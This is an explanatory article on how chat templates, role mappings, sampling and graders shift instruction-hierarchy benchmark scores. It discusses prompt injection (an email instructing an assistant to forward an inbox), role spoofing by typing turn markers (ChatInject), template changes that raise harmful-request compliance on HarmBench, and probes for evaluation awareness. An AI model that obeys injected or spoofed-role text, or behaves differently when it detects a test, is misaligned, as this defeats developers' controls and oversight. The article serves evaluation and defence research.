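# How chat templates, role formats and sampling affect instruction hierarchy scores

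## What an instruction hierarchy score measures, and which test settings it depends on

A large language model in an application receives standing instructions from the developer, requests from the user, and documents from tools such as a search engine. An instruction hierarchy ranks these sources. When two of them give instructions that no single reply can satisfy, the model should follow the higher-ranked one. A hierarchy score is the share of such conflicts in which the model does so.

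Besides the model's weights, an instruction hierarchy score depends on the program that formats the messages, the server that passes them on, the random sampling that picks the words of the reply, and the checker that grades it. Changing any one of these can change the score, even if the weights stay the same.

### Where the ranking comes from

In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI proposed the ranking as a defence against attacks. In one example, a user asks an email assistant to read the latest message, which contains an order to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. A model that gives all text equal authority may obey. The researchers compared this to an operating system that runs every program in kernel mode, with full access to the machine. They ranked the system message, which the application's developer writes, above the user's messages, and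 ranked those above anything a tool returns. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model of the time, to follow lower-ranked instructions that are consistent with the higher ones and to ignore or refuse those that are not.

"The Instruction Hierarchy" defines misaligned instructions broadly. Its definition includes a user asking a car-sales bot to explain the Navier-Stokes equation, which contradicts nothing the developer wrote. Tests of the hierarchy mostly use instructions that cannot both be followed, which are easier to grade.

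A model can tell the sources of messages apart because each message has a role, such as system, user or tool, marked by special tokens in the text. OpenAI later added a developer role. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) gives system messages the highest priority, followed by developer, user and tool messages.

Developers want an instruction hierarchy because they cannot foresee what text their product will receive from users and web pages. For example, a translation bot should translate the commands in a text rather than carry them out. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) describes the hierarchy as a core mechanism for keeping these systems controllable, and notes that it was brittle in recent evaluations.

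Developer instructions do not always take priority. OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* separates a small set of hard rules, which neither developers nor users can override, from a larger set of defaults, which both can. For example, a user who asks for a roast should generally get one despite a default policy against abuse. OpenAI revised the spec in October 2026, and its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* puts more weight on judgment in cases that instructions don't cover. The revision keeps the chain of command. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the company sets boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the work subject to both.

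### The benchmarks that recur

Researchers measure this with conflict tests, items in which two sources give instructions that no single reply can satisfy. Three collections of these tests come up often.

*IHEval* (Zhang, Li et al., 2025) contains 3,538 examples across nine tasks, including following formatting rules, extracting verbs, guarding a password and reading tool output. Each task has three versions. The reference version puts all instructions in one user message, the aligned version spreads compatible instructions across several roles, and the conflict version uses instructions that conflict across roles. GPT-4o, the best of 13 models, averaged 91.9 on the reference version and 70.0 on the conflict version.

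*Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) combines 100 writing tasks with six pairs of contradictory constraints, such as English against French, or at least 300 words against fewer than 50. Each constraint in a pair takes a turn in the system message, for a total of 1,200 items. Six models followed a constraint given alone 74.8 to 90.8% of the time. When the constraints conflicted, the models followed only the one in the system message at average rates of 9.6 to 45.8%.

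Both earlier studies tested models from 2024, so their scores are dated, though their designs are still current. The newest of the three, *IH-BENCHMARK* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026), has 2,688 scenarios, 2,323 of them with a conflict, either between system and user or between user and tool output. It tested 32 model configurations, some of which are the same model with a different reasoning setting, and overall scores ranged from 32.9% to 97.8%. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) uses parts of both IHEval and IH-Benchmark to check whether a training method carries over to new tests.

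### One item, from message to score

Suppose a system message tells the model to reply with only one JSON object, because another program will read the reply. (JSON is a structured text format with braces and named fields.) The user asks for the capital of Portugal in an ordinary sentence, not JSON. A short program then checks whether the reply parses as a JSON object.

Guo and colleagues give an exact rule for the right outcome. Let B₀ be the set of all possible replies, and let Cᵢ be the set of replies that the i-th source accepts, counting down from the highest rank. Then

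Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if that intersection is not empty, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

For the JSON item, B₁ is the set of JSON objects and the user's set C₂ is the set of ordinary sentences. The two sets don't overlap, so B₂ stays equal to B₁ and the model should send something like `{"answer": "Lisbon"}`. If the user had asked for Spanish instead, the intersection would contain JSON objects with Spanish text, and the model should satisfy both sources. It is easy to write an item whose instructions don't actually conflict. For example, one task in *IH-Challenge* has the instruction "Output must be valid JSON." A sentence inside quotation marks is also valid JSON, so a model could arguably satisfy both sources with it. Asking for a JSON object rules out that response.

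On its way to a score the item goes through six stages, and each leaves the tester something to decide.

| Stage | Settings it leaves open |
|---|---|
| Messages | Role, position and wording of each instruction; where the task itself stands; what else the system message contains |
| API or serving software | Role mapping; provider and gateway; model version; any text the software adds |
| Chat template | Native or substitute template; whether it has a system role; where it puts tool definitions |
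| Sampled reply | Temperature and other sampling limits; random seed; reasoning effort; maximum length; number of draws |
| Checker | Tolerance for extra text and markup; treatment of refusals, questions and empty replies |
| Average | Weight of each item; whether undecided replies count; which errors drop out |

The tester first chooses where to put each part of the prompt. The JSON rule could go in a system message or a developer message. Both outrank the user, but the choice can affect the score. Guo and colleagues ran GPT-5-Mini on TensorTrust, a set of attacks on password-guarding prompts. It scored 0.86 with the protected instruction in the system message and 0.76 with it in the developer message. On Gandalf, another password test, the scores were 0.99 and 0.98, so subtracting a constant would not correct for the difference. The placement of the task, such as the question about Portugal,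 can also matter. When Geng and colleagues repeated the task in the system message as well as the user message, GPT-4o's rate on their simple instructions fell from 47.0% to 31.3%.

The messages then go to an API, or to serving software if the tester runs the model locally. There, a role mapping converts the role the caller sends into the role the model receives, which may differ. McCauley and colleagues sent most requests through LiteLLM, a gateway program, to services run by OpenAI, Amazon and xAI, and hosted the Gemma 4 models themselves using the serving program vLLM. Their 32 configurations therefore reached the models by several routes. If one route turned system messages into user messages, the checker would not detect it.

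The model's chat template, a small program, then joins the list of messages into the single text that the model reads. Zhang and colleagues point out that some models did not support system messages and others did not distinguish them from user messages. Such a model receives the JSON item as two contradictory sentences from the same speaker, so neither sentence outranks the other.

The model turns this text into probabilities for the next token (a word or piece of a word), draws one, and repeats. If the model produces the JSON object with probability 0.6, a single draw scores either 0 or 1, so estimating the 0.6 takes many draws. Temperature, the number that divides the token scores before the draw, changes that probability. Zhang and colleagues set it to 0 to get the same output each time. McCauley and colleagues kept each provider's defaults and ran every scenario five times, with a cap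 of 8,192 tokens on the completion. A cap can also change the score on this item, because a JSON object cut off before its closing brace does not parse.

The checker involves many decisions that are easy to miss, because it looks like the most objective stage. If a reply contains a correct object inside a code fence (markup that displays text as code), a bare parser rejects it, whereas Guo and colleagues remove this formatting difference before grading. Another reply might give the correct object after a line of apology. For many of its tasks, IHEval averages a strict score on the whole reply with a loose score that may ignore the first line, the last line or the markup. This second reply would fail the strict check and pass the loose one, earning half a point.

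A plain-language refusal fails the JSON check, even though it doesn't give the user the requested sentence either. A reply that asks which format to use also fails. Zhang and colleagues defend marking such questions down because they give the user's input the same priority as the developer's command. That is reasonable when a program is waiting for the reply, but less obviously so for a chatbot that talks to people. Some requirements don't suit a parser, and 1,103 of the IH-Benchmark scenarios use another language model to judge at least part of the verdict.

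Finally, the score depends on which replies are in the denominator. Geng and colleagues sort replies into those that satisfy only the higher-ranked constraint (share R1), only the lower-ranked one (R2), or neither (R3). One possible score is R1. Another is R1 / (R1 + R2), which counts only replies that follow exactly one of the two instructions. In the replies where GPT-4o openly mentioned the conflict, R1 was 47.9%, R2 0.7% and R3 51.4%, so the first score is 47.9% and the second is 98.6%. Both scores are valid, but the first includes every failure to produce a usable answer, while the second isolates the choice between the two sources.

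The overall score also depends on how a benchmark weights its parts. IH-Benchmark gives system-user and user-tool conflicts equal weight, although 1,824 of its 2,323 conflict scenarios involve tool output. Grok 4.20 with reasoning switched on scored 92.7% on system-user conflicts and 61.2% on user-tool conflicts, for an overall score of about 77%. Weighting by the number of scenarios would lower that to 68%.

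### Why the same weights get a different score

Suppose a model scores 80% on a set of items like the JSON one in one configuration and 65% in another, with the same weights. (A configuration is the full set of test settings, including weights, template, sampling and serving software.) The gap can arise in three ways, which require different responses.

The model's priorities may themselves depend on the setting. *Position, Role or Label?*, an October 2026 study of conflicts in AI agents, reports that gpt-oss, OpenAI's family of open-weight models, followed a developer message that came last in about 88% of conflicts. The models followed the same text in only 54 to 63% of conflicts when it appeared with a label inside a user message. A developer can use a finding like this by putting a rule where the model is most likely to follow it.

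A score may also reflect a different conflict from the one the test's author intended. This is easiest to see when the system role is missing, but it can be much harder to spot. *Position, Role or Label?* found the opposite pattern in tasks that call a tool or write a file, where models followed an operator's rule that came first less often when it was a real system message than when it was labelled user text. But the chat templates write the tool definitions into the system or developer turn, so moving the rule there changed both its role and the text around it. The comparison cannot separate the effects of these two changes.

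A test item also fails to measure how a model handles conflicting instructions if the model already fails at the task without a conflict. In one IHEval task, the model fetches a web page and works on its text. LLaMA-3.1-70B scored 89.0 on this task with everything in a single message, 20.3 with the same compatible instructions split across separate roles, and 2.2 when the instructions conflicted. Most of the drop occurred while the instructions were still compatible, so the 2.2 is poor evidence of how the model prioritizes them. Scores can also be too high if the conflict never reaches the model. An agent that never opens the document containing the hostile instruction passes without having resisted it. McCauley and colleagues therefore checked how often their agents made the necessary tool call, and found that they did so in 98.3% of evaluations.

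The remaining possibility is chance. Across five runs of IH-Benchmark, the largest standard deviation of an overall score was 2.5 percentage points, for Kimi K2 Thinking, so chance alone would be enough to explain a gap of two or three points between two single runs of that model. Scores vary more on small test sets. If a model has a 0.6 chance of passing each of 100 independent items, the standard deviation of its score from run to run is about 5 points.

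These causes can act together, and the tester can't distinguish them from the score alone. Sampling replies repeatedly lets the tester estimate how much the score varies by chance. To check delivery, the tester prints the exact text that the model received in both configurations and sees whether the JSON rule is still in a system message, with the same words around it. If it is, and there are many samples and the checker treats both sets of replies alike, then a drop from 80% to 65% is probably due to the model itself.

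## How a chat template turns messages into the text a model reads

A chat model reads a conversation as one continuous text, formatted by its chat template. When a test gives the model two conflicting instructions, the template determines whether they are labeled as coming from two speakers or one, and what other text appears around them.

### From a message list to tokens

Most open-weight models are available through Hugging Face, a company that also maintains Transformers, a Python library for running them. In Transformers, a chat template is a program in Jinja, a small language for generating text. It comes with the model's tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens, and it receives the conversation as a variable named `messages`. Hugging Face's *Advanced Usage and Customizing Your Chat Templates* explains a simplified template for the chat model Zephyr, which has three steps:

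1. For each message, write the role name between two delimiters, on its own line.
2. Write the content of the message, then a token that marks its end.
3. After the last message, if the caller has switched on an option named `add_generation_prompt`, write the marker that opens the assistant's turn.

The third step cues the model to answer. Without this cue, a model trained with one may continue the user's message. On the JSON item from the previous section, it might add a second question about Portugal, which the checker would record as a reply that follows neither instruction. Some formats need no separate cue, because the marker that ends the user's message serves as the cue.

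Many templates have a separate branch for each role. Hugging Face gives an example, in the style of an early Llama format, that has branches only for user, system and assistant messages, so a developer message would be dropped without an error. If the JSON rule were in that message, the model would answer in prose, and the tester would count it as disobeying a rule that was missing from its input. The simple ChatML template instead copies any role name the caller supplies, so a developer message would arrive under a name the model may not have been trained on. A template can also call `raise_exception` to stop the program with an error message, which is the best of the three outcomes for a tester.

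The tokenizer then turns the text into numbers, one per token. The markers around each turn are normally special tokens, each with its own number, which the tokenizer never splits. When the tokenizer treats the same characters as ordinary text, it splits them into several tokens for punctuation and pieces of words. The two versions look the same on a screen, but the model has learned a separate vector for the special token, from training text in which it marked the edge of a turn. In *Adapting Chat Language Models Using Only Target Unlabeled Language Data*, Yamaguchi, Morishita and colleagues (2024) trained chat models further on plain text in new languages. They expected this to damage the special tokens' vectors, so they copied the original vectors back afterwards.

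The software determines whether characters that a user types stay ordinary text. A Jinja template joins markers and message contents into one string, with no record of where each character came from. If the tokenizer then converts every marker it recognizes into a special token, a user who types the right characters can open a false system turn. *Position, Role or Label?* cites an attack of this kind, ChatInject, which succeeds more often because it formats text inside a tool's output as chat turns. In a conflict test with such text, the tester has to check the token numbers, because the printed string is the same whether or not the markers were converted.

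### The same conflict in four formats

Suppose the system message is "Reply only with a JSON object." and the user message is "In plain prose, what is the capital of Portugal?" JSON versus prose is one of the 41 pairs of conflicting constraints in *How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026). The table shows the text that four model families would receive if no tools were available, with the special tokens described in words.

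| Format | Rendered prompt, in order |
|---|---|
| ChatML, as in Qwen 3 | Turn-start marker, the word "system", line break, *Reply only with a JSON object.*, turn-end marker; turn-start marker, the word "user", line break, *In plain prose, what is the capital of Portugal?*, turn-end marker; turn-start marker, the word "assistant", line break |
| Llama 3.1 | Text-start marker; the word "system" between two header markers, a line with the knowledge cutoff, a line with the date, *Reply only with a JSON object.*, turn-end marker; the word "user" between two header markers, *In plain prose, what is the capital of Portugal?*, turn-end marker; the word "assistant" between two header markers |
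| Gemma 3 | Text-start marker; turn-start marker, the word "user", line break, *Reply only with a JSON object.*, blank line, *In plain prose, what is the capital of Portugal?*, turn-end marker; turn-start marker, the word "model", line break |
| Harmony, as in gpt-oss | Start marker, the word "system", message marker, lines on identity, knowledge cutoff, date, reasoning effort and channels, end marker; start marker, the word "developer", message marker, the heading "Instructions", *Reply only with a JSON object.*, end marker; start marker, the word "user", message marker, *In plain prose, what is the capital of Portugal?*, end marker; start marker, the word "assistant" |

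In ChatML, system and user turns use the same markers and differ only in the role name, which the template writes as a plain word. Any extra authority the system message has therefore comes from what the model learned in training about turns that begin with the word "system". Llama 3.1 also writes the role name as ordinary text, but places it between two special tokens. Its system turn also contains two lines that the application developer did not write.

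Gemma 3 has no system role. As Balp-Straffon and colleagues describe, its template puts the system content into the user's turn, so the system and user instructions share one role. A test script that sends a system message still runs without an error, and Hugging Face's *Chat Templates*, a guide for its training library TRL, describes the Gemma 3 template as supporting system messages. Printing the prompt reveals the problem, because no turn is labelled "system".

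The missing role also undermines the same-channel control, in which both instructions arrive in one user message. Gemma 3's template turns the conflict and its control into almost the same text, so the difference between their scores should be close to zero whatever the model has learned about authority. Balp-Straffon and colleagues found almost no difference for Gemma-3-27B and suggest the template as a plausible cause.

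OpenAI trained gpt-oss on the harmony format and warns that the models will not work correctly without it. Harmony uses a system message and a developer message for what other formats put in one system message. The system message holds the model's identity, its knowledge cutoff, the current date, the reasoning effort, and a list of channels, which are labelled streams for reasoning, tool calls and final answers. The developer message holds the application's own instructions. *Chat Template Description*, from the documentation of the training toolkit XTuner, makes the same distinction between metadata in the system role and instructions in the developer role.

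A "system against user" test on gpt-oss is therefore usually a test of developer against user. *Position, Role or Label?* puts the operator's line in the developer message and leaves the system message unchanged. Testing whether gpt-oss ranks system above developer would require putting a rule in the system message, which normally contains only settings, so the result might have little bearing on ordinary use.

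### What templates add or move

Hugging Face's *Chat templates* shows how to see the rendered prompt. In Transformers, this call returns it as a string:

`tokenizer.apply_chat_template(messages, tokenize=False, add_generation_prompt=True)`

If the test later tokenizes that string, it should set `add_special_tokens=False`, because the string already contains the special tokens and some tokenizers would otherwise add a second start marker. Printing a conflict item next to its control is the easiest way to find the changes below.

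**Default system prompts.** If the first message isn't a system message, the Qwen2 template, which Hugging Face prints in full, inserts a system turn that reads "You are a helpful assistant." Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3’s Chat Template Teaches Us* (2025) quotes Qwen2.5's longer default, "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud. You are a helpful assistant."

The default system prompt spoils any control that is supposed to have no system message. When a tester moves the JSON rule from the system turn to the user turn, the prompt still has a system turn, now containing a sentence about being helpful, which may itself favour the user. In Qwen2's code, an empty system message suppresses the default but leaves an empty system turn. If the user's message comes first and the system message last, the prompt contains two system turns, with the default at the top. Qwen 3 has no default prompt,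 so the same pair of test scripts makes a cleaner comparison on Qwen 3 than on Qwen2.5.

Llama 3.1's template writes two date lines in a system turn even when the caller sends no system message, so a same-channel control on this model also contains a system turn. The date is 26 July 2024 unless the caller supplies another. Other templates insert the current date, which Jinja templates in Transformers can get by calling a function. The Rust rendering library documented in docs.rs' *hf chat template* offers a fixed clock for tests that need the same output each time. The date in gpt-oss prompts also changes, from 28 June 2025 in OpenAI's example to 10 August 2025 in a user's printout in a Hugging Face discussion.

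For the JSON item, the template's changing date matters mostly because a rerun the next day sends a different prompt, even if every setting in the test script is the same. The date matters more when the test item is a conflict about dates. If the developer's rule is to treat today as 1 March and the user gives a different date, the template adds a third, and on Llama 3.1 it appears in the same turn as the developer's rule. The tester can find the added date by printing the prompt and searching it for the year.

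**Tool definitions.** A model that may call tools needs their names and parameters in its prompt. According to *Position, Role or Label?*, both Qwen 3 and Qwen 3.5 put the list in the first system turn, together with the operator's message if that comes first. Harmony puts the list in a developer message, and OpenAI's example also has a line in the system message specifying which channel tool calls must use. Offering gpt-oss a single tool can therefore change both higher-ranked messages.

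Conflict tests are at risk when they compare a system-user conflict without tools to a user-tool conflict with tools. The two prompts differ in more than the source of the lower-ranked instruction, because the JSON rule in the second shares its turn with a block of tool definitions. A control without a system message has a similar problem on Qwen, because the tool list creates a system turn. Some models have two templates, and Transformers switches to the one named `tool_use` when the caller passes tools. A tester can print the prompt with and without tools and compare everything outside the tool's message. Offering the same tools in every version of an item, including versions that don't need them, keeps the surrounding text the same.

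The program that runs the template can also change the text. Hugging Face warns that versions of Jinja in languages other than Python may print a list with double quotation marks where Python prints single ones. The same tool list can therefore be formatted differently on two servers that use the same template file.

**Thinking blocks.** Reasoning models write their reasoning between two tags before they answer. If the caller sets `enable_thinking` to false, Qwen 3's template starts the assistant's turn with an empty pair of these tags, and the model continues as if it had finished reasoning. The template for QwQ, an earlier reasoning model from Qwen, always wrote the opening tag, which forced the model to reason. An empty block is fine in a test that compares thinking with no thinking, but setting the flag in only one program spoils a comparison between two models or two servers. The end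 of the printed prompt shows whether the template added an empty block, an opening tag or neither.

In conversations with several turns, Qwen 3's template finds the latest user message that isn't a tool result, deletes the reasoning from assistant messages before it, and keeps the reasoning after it. Suppose a test delivers the same hostile instruction in the middle of a task, once as a new user message and once as a tool result. The template deletes the model's earlier reasoning in the first case and keeps it in the second. A difference in the scores could then come from the role or from the missing reasoning, and only a printout of the full conversation would show that both had changed.

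The TRL guide documents a smaller effect in the same template. If an assistant message after the latest user message has no reasoning, the template adds an empty thinking block when that message is last, but omits the block once a tool message follows. Some kinds of training require earlier text to stay the same as the conversation grows, so TRL replaces the template for them.

**Late system messages.** Qwen 3's template renders a system message wherever it appears, while Qwen 3.5's accepts one only as the first message. *Position, Role or Label?* compares real system messages with labelled user text, placing each before and after the opposing instruction. This gives four layouts on Qwen 3 but three on Qwen 3.5, which can't place a system message after the opposing instruction. Each model and thinking mode therefore has 4,320 trials for Qwen 3 and 3,240 for Qwen 3.5.

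Qwen 3.5's template raises an error when the system message comes last, so the model can't be used to test whether that position gives the message more or less authority. The error is easy to notice unless the test program hides it. A program could do so by skipping failed items, which would leave an average over only the system-first items, or by moving the message to the front, which would report the same layout twice under two names. The study's own program checks every request before sending it and blocks any message that the model's format would drop, rename or reject. Harmony does allow the late position and keeps a later developer message where the caller put it.

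### Templates that change after a model's release

A chat template is stored in a file separate from the model's weights, so its maintainers can edit it without changing the weights. The clearest record of such an edit is for gpt-oss, which OpenAI released in early August 2025. Within a week, ai-modelscope and Gallouédec (2025) recorded in *Update chat_template.jinja* that two line breaks had moved. They used to come before the tool list, and now follow the developer's instructions whether or not there are tools. The JSON item has no tools, so its prompt gained a blank line after the rule. The effect on a score is probably small, but Hugging Face advises template writers to match the training format exactly, including its whitespace.

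The Hugging Face discussion that contains the August printout shows that it can be hard to establish what that format is. Users compared the template for gpt-oss-120b with OpenAI's written guide and its harmony library, and found differences among them. The template left out a special token that the model writes before the arguments of a tool call. It also kept old reasoning that, on one user's reading of the guide, it should have removed, and a maintainer proposed a fix. Another apparent error, in the token that ends earlier replies, was a mistake in the guide. The template's maintainers said they had generally followed the library's output because much of the specification was still changing during development. Checking a rendered prompt against the documentation may therefore not show whether it is correct. For gpt-oss, the library is the better reference on the end token, though a caller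 still has to specify the token before tool arguments by hand.

A later proposal on Hugging Face suggests that a few words in the system message can change benchmark scores a great deal. The gpt-oss-20b template listed the commentary channel as valid even when the request had no tools. A contributor removed the channel from the list in that case and ran a tool-calling benchmark in which requests passed no tools. The score rose from 1.8% to 36.6% on simple Python functions and from 13.0% to 56.5% on JavaScript. It fell from 99.9% to 93.8% on items where the right response is to make no call. According to the contributor, the old template often led to silent failures, which had counted as correct on those items.

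These are one contributor's figures, and the benchmark doesn't test instruction hierarchies. Still, the same fault could raise or lower a hierarchy score. A reply with nothing in the final channel fails a rule to answer in JSON but passes a rule never to reveal a password, even though the model answered neither item.

Other template faults stop a test outright. Hugging Face's *Fix TypeError when an assistant tool call has content* reports that the gpt-oss template crashed on an assistant message that contained a tool call and null in place of text. OpenAI's Chat Completions API returns messages in that form, so an agent test that sends the model's own turn back to it would fail at the second step. If the test program drops items with errors, it is most likely to lose the user-tool conflicts that need several steps.

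Copies of a model can have different chat templates from the developer's original. In *Chat template differs from OpenAI's. Is it expected?*, a user printed the same chat with the 20B and 120B versions of gpt-oss as repackaged by Unsloth, a company that makes training software. The two prompts differed from each other and from OpenAI's. A third party has also published *Qwen Fixed Chat Templates* on Hugging Face, a replacement template for Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.8. The publisher describes it as a fix for rendering errors in the official files, and it has reached version 22.3. Someone who downloads a copy with a changed template may unknowingly use it in a conflict test and still report the correct model name.

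## Testing open models outside their native chat template

Anyone who has a model's weights can send it text in any format, including one that its developer never used in training. This sometimes happens by accident, as with the altered copies of gpt-oss, and sometimes deliberately, as when a tester wants to give thirty models the same input. The model usually still produces a readable answer, so a conflict test still yields a score.

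*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that every stage of training that turns a text predictor into an assistant relies on the chat template's formatting. A model may therefore give system messages less priority in any other format.

### Ways to depart from the native template

The most drastic change is to use no template. The tester joins the rule "Reply only with a JSON object." and the question about Portugal into one string, without marking them as coming from two speakers. The conflict and its same-channel control become the same string, as they nearly do with Gemma 3, so the score reflects only which of the two sentences the model tends to follow. The string also lacks the marker that cues the model to answer.

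Another model family's template keeps the system and user messages separate but marks them with the wrong tokens. If a tester sends a ChatML prompt to Llama 3.1, the tokenizer treats the ChatML markers as ordinary text because it has no special tokens for them. The prompt still contains the word "system", but not the header markers that surrounded it throughout Llama's chat training. The model might still treat the message as a system message if it learned to rely on the word rather than the markers.

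Some scripts imitate the native chat format by hand instead of calling the template. The resulting prompt can look identical to the native one when printed, even though the tokenizer reads its markers as ordinary text instead of special tokens. The script may also omit a line break or Llama 3.1's date lines. Other scripts use a generic layout with headings such as "### Instruction:" and "### Response:".

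The smallest departure from the native template is one wrong or missing token. If the marker that ends the system message is missing, the JSON rule runs into the header of the user's turn, though that header still marks a new speaker. If the role names are missing, the model receives two separate turns with nothing to show whose they are.

In principle, a model can track roles correctly by looking back to the latest special token that opens a turn and reading the role name after it. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* that a two-layer network could do this. But other cues, such as the style of a message or anything that resembles a header, work almost as well on ordinary training conversations, and the models they tested relied on different mixtures of cues. Attackers exploit this by writing text that looks or sounds like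 it comes from a more trusted role. It also means that the same template change may remove most of the role signal for one model and very little of it for another.

### Shortcuts that stand in for roles

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Role Separation*, looked for such cues by training models to separate system from user text and checking what the models had learned. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on about 2,300 examples with 50 different system instructions. In each example, the user's text could pass for an instruction, and the correct reply treated it as data. They then tested the model on password attacks of a kind absent from the training data, and accuracy on one set, TensorTrust extraction, rose from 4% to 33%.

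The model had mostly learned to recognize types of task. When the researchers swapped the contents of the system and user messages, its replies stayed largely the same. Adding swapped examples to the training data raised the TensorTrust score to 96%, but the model still used a second shortcut, treating closeness to the start of the text as a sign of authority. When the researchers put harmless sentences such as "You are an AI assistant" in the system message before the instruction that mattered, accuracy in one test fell from 100% to below 50% after the first insertion. Inserting empty tokens, or changing only the numbers that mark each token's position, also made the model gradually stop treating the instruction as a system instruction.

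A model's preference for early text could hide the effect of a wrong template. Most conflict tests put the system message first, and nearly every substitute template leaves it there. A model with this preference would still follow the system message after losing every role marker, so its hierarchy score would barely change. The native template can also weaken this position cue by putting date lines or tool definitions before the developer's rule.

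Wang and colleagues also tried to strengthen the markers by training the vectors of Llama's header tokens. With the original training data, this raised the TensorTrust extraction score from 33% to 35%. A large gap between the position numbers of the system and user text raised it to 62%. The header tokens seem to have been a weak signal in this training, which used small models and a narrow set of tasks. Developers' training is far larger and may well teach the markers better.

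Training on hierarchy data can make the role matter less. In a preliminary test, the same researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on data modelled on "The Instruction Hierarchy" and gave it 50 prompts in which a rule required a refusal and an added sentence told the model to ignore the rule. The fine-tuned model refused 99.8% of the time with that sentence in the user message and 99.2% with it in the system message. Before fine-tuning, the rates were 100% and 74%, respectively. The model had apparently learned to disregard the sentence in either role, so it might do well on similar items in almost any template.

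Gemma 2 has no system role, so researchers in one study added one to its template and then fine-tuned the model on the same data as Llama. It reached 70% on TensorTrust extraction, compared with 33% for Llama. A tester who adds a system turn without the fine-tuning gives Gemma 2 a kind of turn it was not trained on.

### What role probes detect

In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained a probe, a simple classifier, to identify roles from a model's internal activations. They took passages of ordinary web text and wrapped each one in the tags of five roles in turn. Because the passages were the same under every tag, the probe could learn only the tags' effect on the activations.

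In a short conversation about gardening, the probe gave gpt-oss-20b's reasoning an average 85% probability of being reasoning when the tags were correct. The average was 83% with all tags removed and 85% with the whole conversation inside user tags. Text in the style of reasoning had nearly the same effect on the activations whether or not it was tagged as reasoning.

One conversation is weak evidence, but a larger comparison using 200 real conversations and four models of 20 to 120 billion parameters supports the same conclusion. When Ye and colleagues moved users' messages into tool tags, the probe still gave them a 76 to 88% probability of being user text. The probability that a token counted as system text fell steadily with its distance from the start of the prompt, and inserting system tags made no difference. This effect of position matches the second shortcut that Wang and colleagues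 found by a different method.

If models read roles this way, removing the template should affect some conflict items less than others. A system message that begins "You are the booking assistant of a hotel chain" is recognizable as one in any format, whereas "Reply only with a JSON object" could come from anyone. *Control Illusion* and the benchmark of Balp-Straffon and colleagues also put each constraint in the system message in some trials and in the user message in others, so its content doesn't indicate its rank. A model can then infer rank only from the template and the order of the messages, so scores on these items should be especially sensitive to a change of template.

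A probe detects information in the activations, but the model may not act on it. Balp-Straffon and colleagues looked for directions in Llama-3.1-8B's activations that separate replies that follow the system from replies that follow the user. Pushing the activations along the direction that separated them best raised system compliance only from 13.2% to 15.6%, while pushing them along an average of four other probes raised it to 53.0%. Ye and colleagues' probe results therefore make it plausible that a model can do without its tags, but confirming this requires testing the model's replies.

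### How far a hierarchy score could move

No published experiment seems to keep the weights and conflict items fixed, change only the template, and measure how often the model follows the system message. The closest evidence is from Balp-Straffon and colleagues, who tested eight models, each in its usual format. For each model, they calculated a System Authority Delta, which is how often the model follows an instruction in the system message minus how often it follows the same instruction at the start of a single user message. Gemma-3-27B, which has no system role, had a delta of +0.02. The missing role may not be the only reason for this low delta, since the small Gemma-4-E2B had a delta of −0.03 while the larger Gemma-4-31B had one of +0.45.

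The deltas also give a rough estimate of how much a bad template could change scores. Suppose a substitute format erased the difference between system and user text and changed nothing else. Each model would then score the same on conflicts as on its same-channel control. Gemma-4-31B's score would fall by 45 points and gpt-oss-20b's by 20. Llama-3.1-8B's score would rise by 29 points, because it follows an instruction less often in the system message than in the control (a delta of −0.29). A faulty template could therefore make the model with the weakest hierarchy look much better, so testers can't assume that it always lowers scores.

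### What a changed template does to other behaviour

Experiments on refusal, evaluation awareness and mathematics have varied the template directly. None of them measured instruction hierarchy.

The most detailed figures on refusal come from *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*. Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) mainly studied what happens when a small model learns from a larger one, but they also tested the original small models in five formats. They used 1,600 prompts from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, and another model judged the responses. The table gives the percentage of requests that each model carried out.

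| Format | Llama 3.2 3B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native template | 12.2 | 11.6 | 17.7 |
| Native, without start-of-text and end-of-turn tokens | 16.4 | 15.7 | 32.4 |
| Native, without role tags | 22.3 | 17.8 | 48.8 |
| Generic instruction layout | 35.4 | 17.8 | 33.9 |
| Request alone | 35.7 | 14.5 | 32.1 |

Every departure from the native template raised the rate in every model. Sending the request alone added 23.5 points for Llama but only 2.9 for Gemma. The 1,600 prompts cover only 320 harmful behaviours, with five prompts for each, so the sampling error is larger than it would be for 1,600 independent prompts. Gemma's increase could be due to chance, but Llama's is far too large for that. Qwen did worse with a damaged template than with none, so a format that looks closer to the native one isn't necessarily safer.

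Two of the changes alter the prompt's content as well as its format. The generic layout includes an instruction to write a response that "appropriately completes the request", which is itself an instruction to comply. Qwen2.5's native template includes a default system prompt that the bare request lacks, so the Qwen figures reflect the loss of both the markers and a sentence about being a helpful assistant.

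Developers train both refusal and instruction hierarchy through the chat template, and the refusal results of Budathoki and colleagues show that behaviour learned this way can weaken without the template. But each of their test items contains only one request from one speaker, so the results don't show how models rank conflicting instructions. A model could refuse less often without its template and still rank system messages above user messages, or it could keep refusing and lose that ranking.

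*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) tested how well probes could separate test prompts from ordinary use. The study built its probes from 203 written examples and evaluated them on prompts from a second set of 400. It ran gpt-oss-20b with Hugging Face's default template, a mock version of harmony, and another Jinja template. Peak separation was substantially higher with the default, though the study gives the values only in a plot. Hugging Face's template already produces harmony text, so the probe result changed even though the mock version imitated much the same format. Because the study measured activations in only one model here, the result supports checking an imitation token by token, but not any particular correction to a score.

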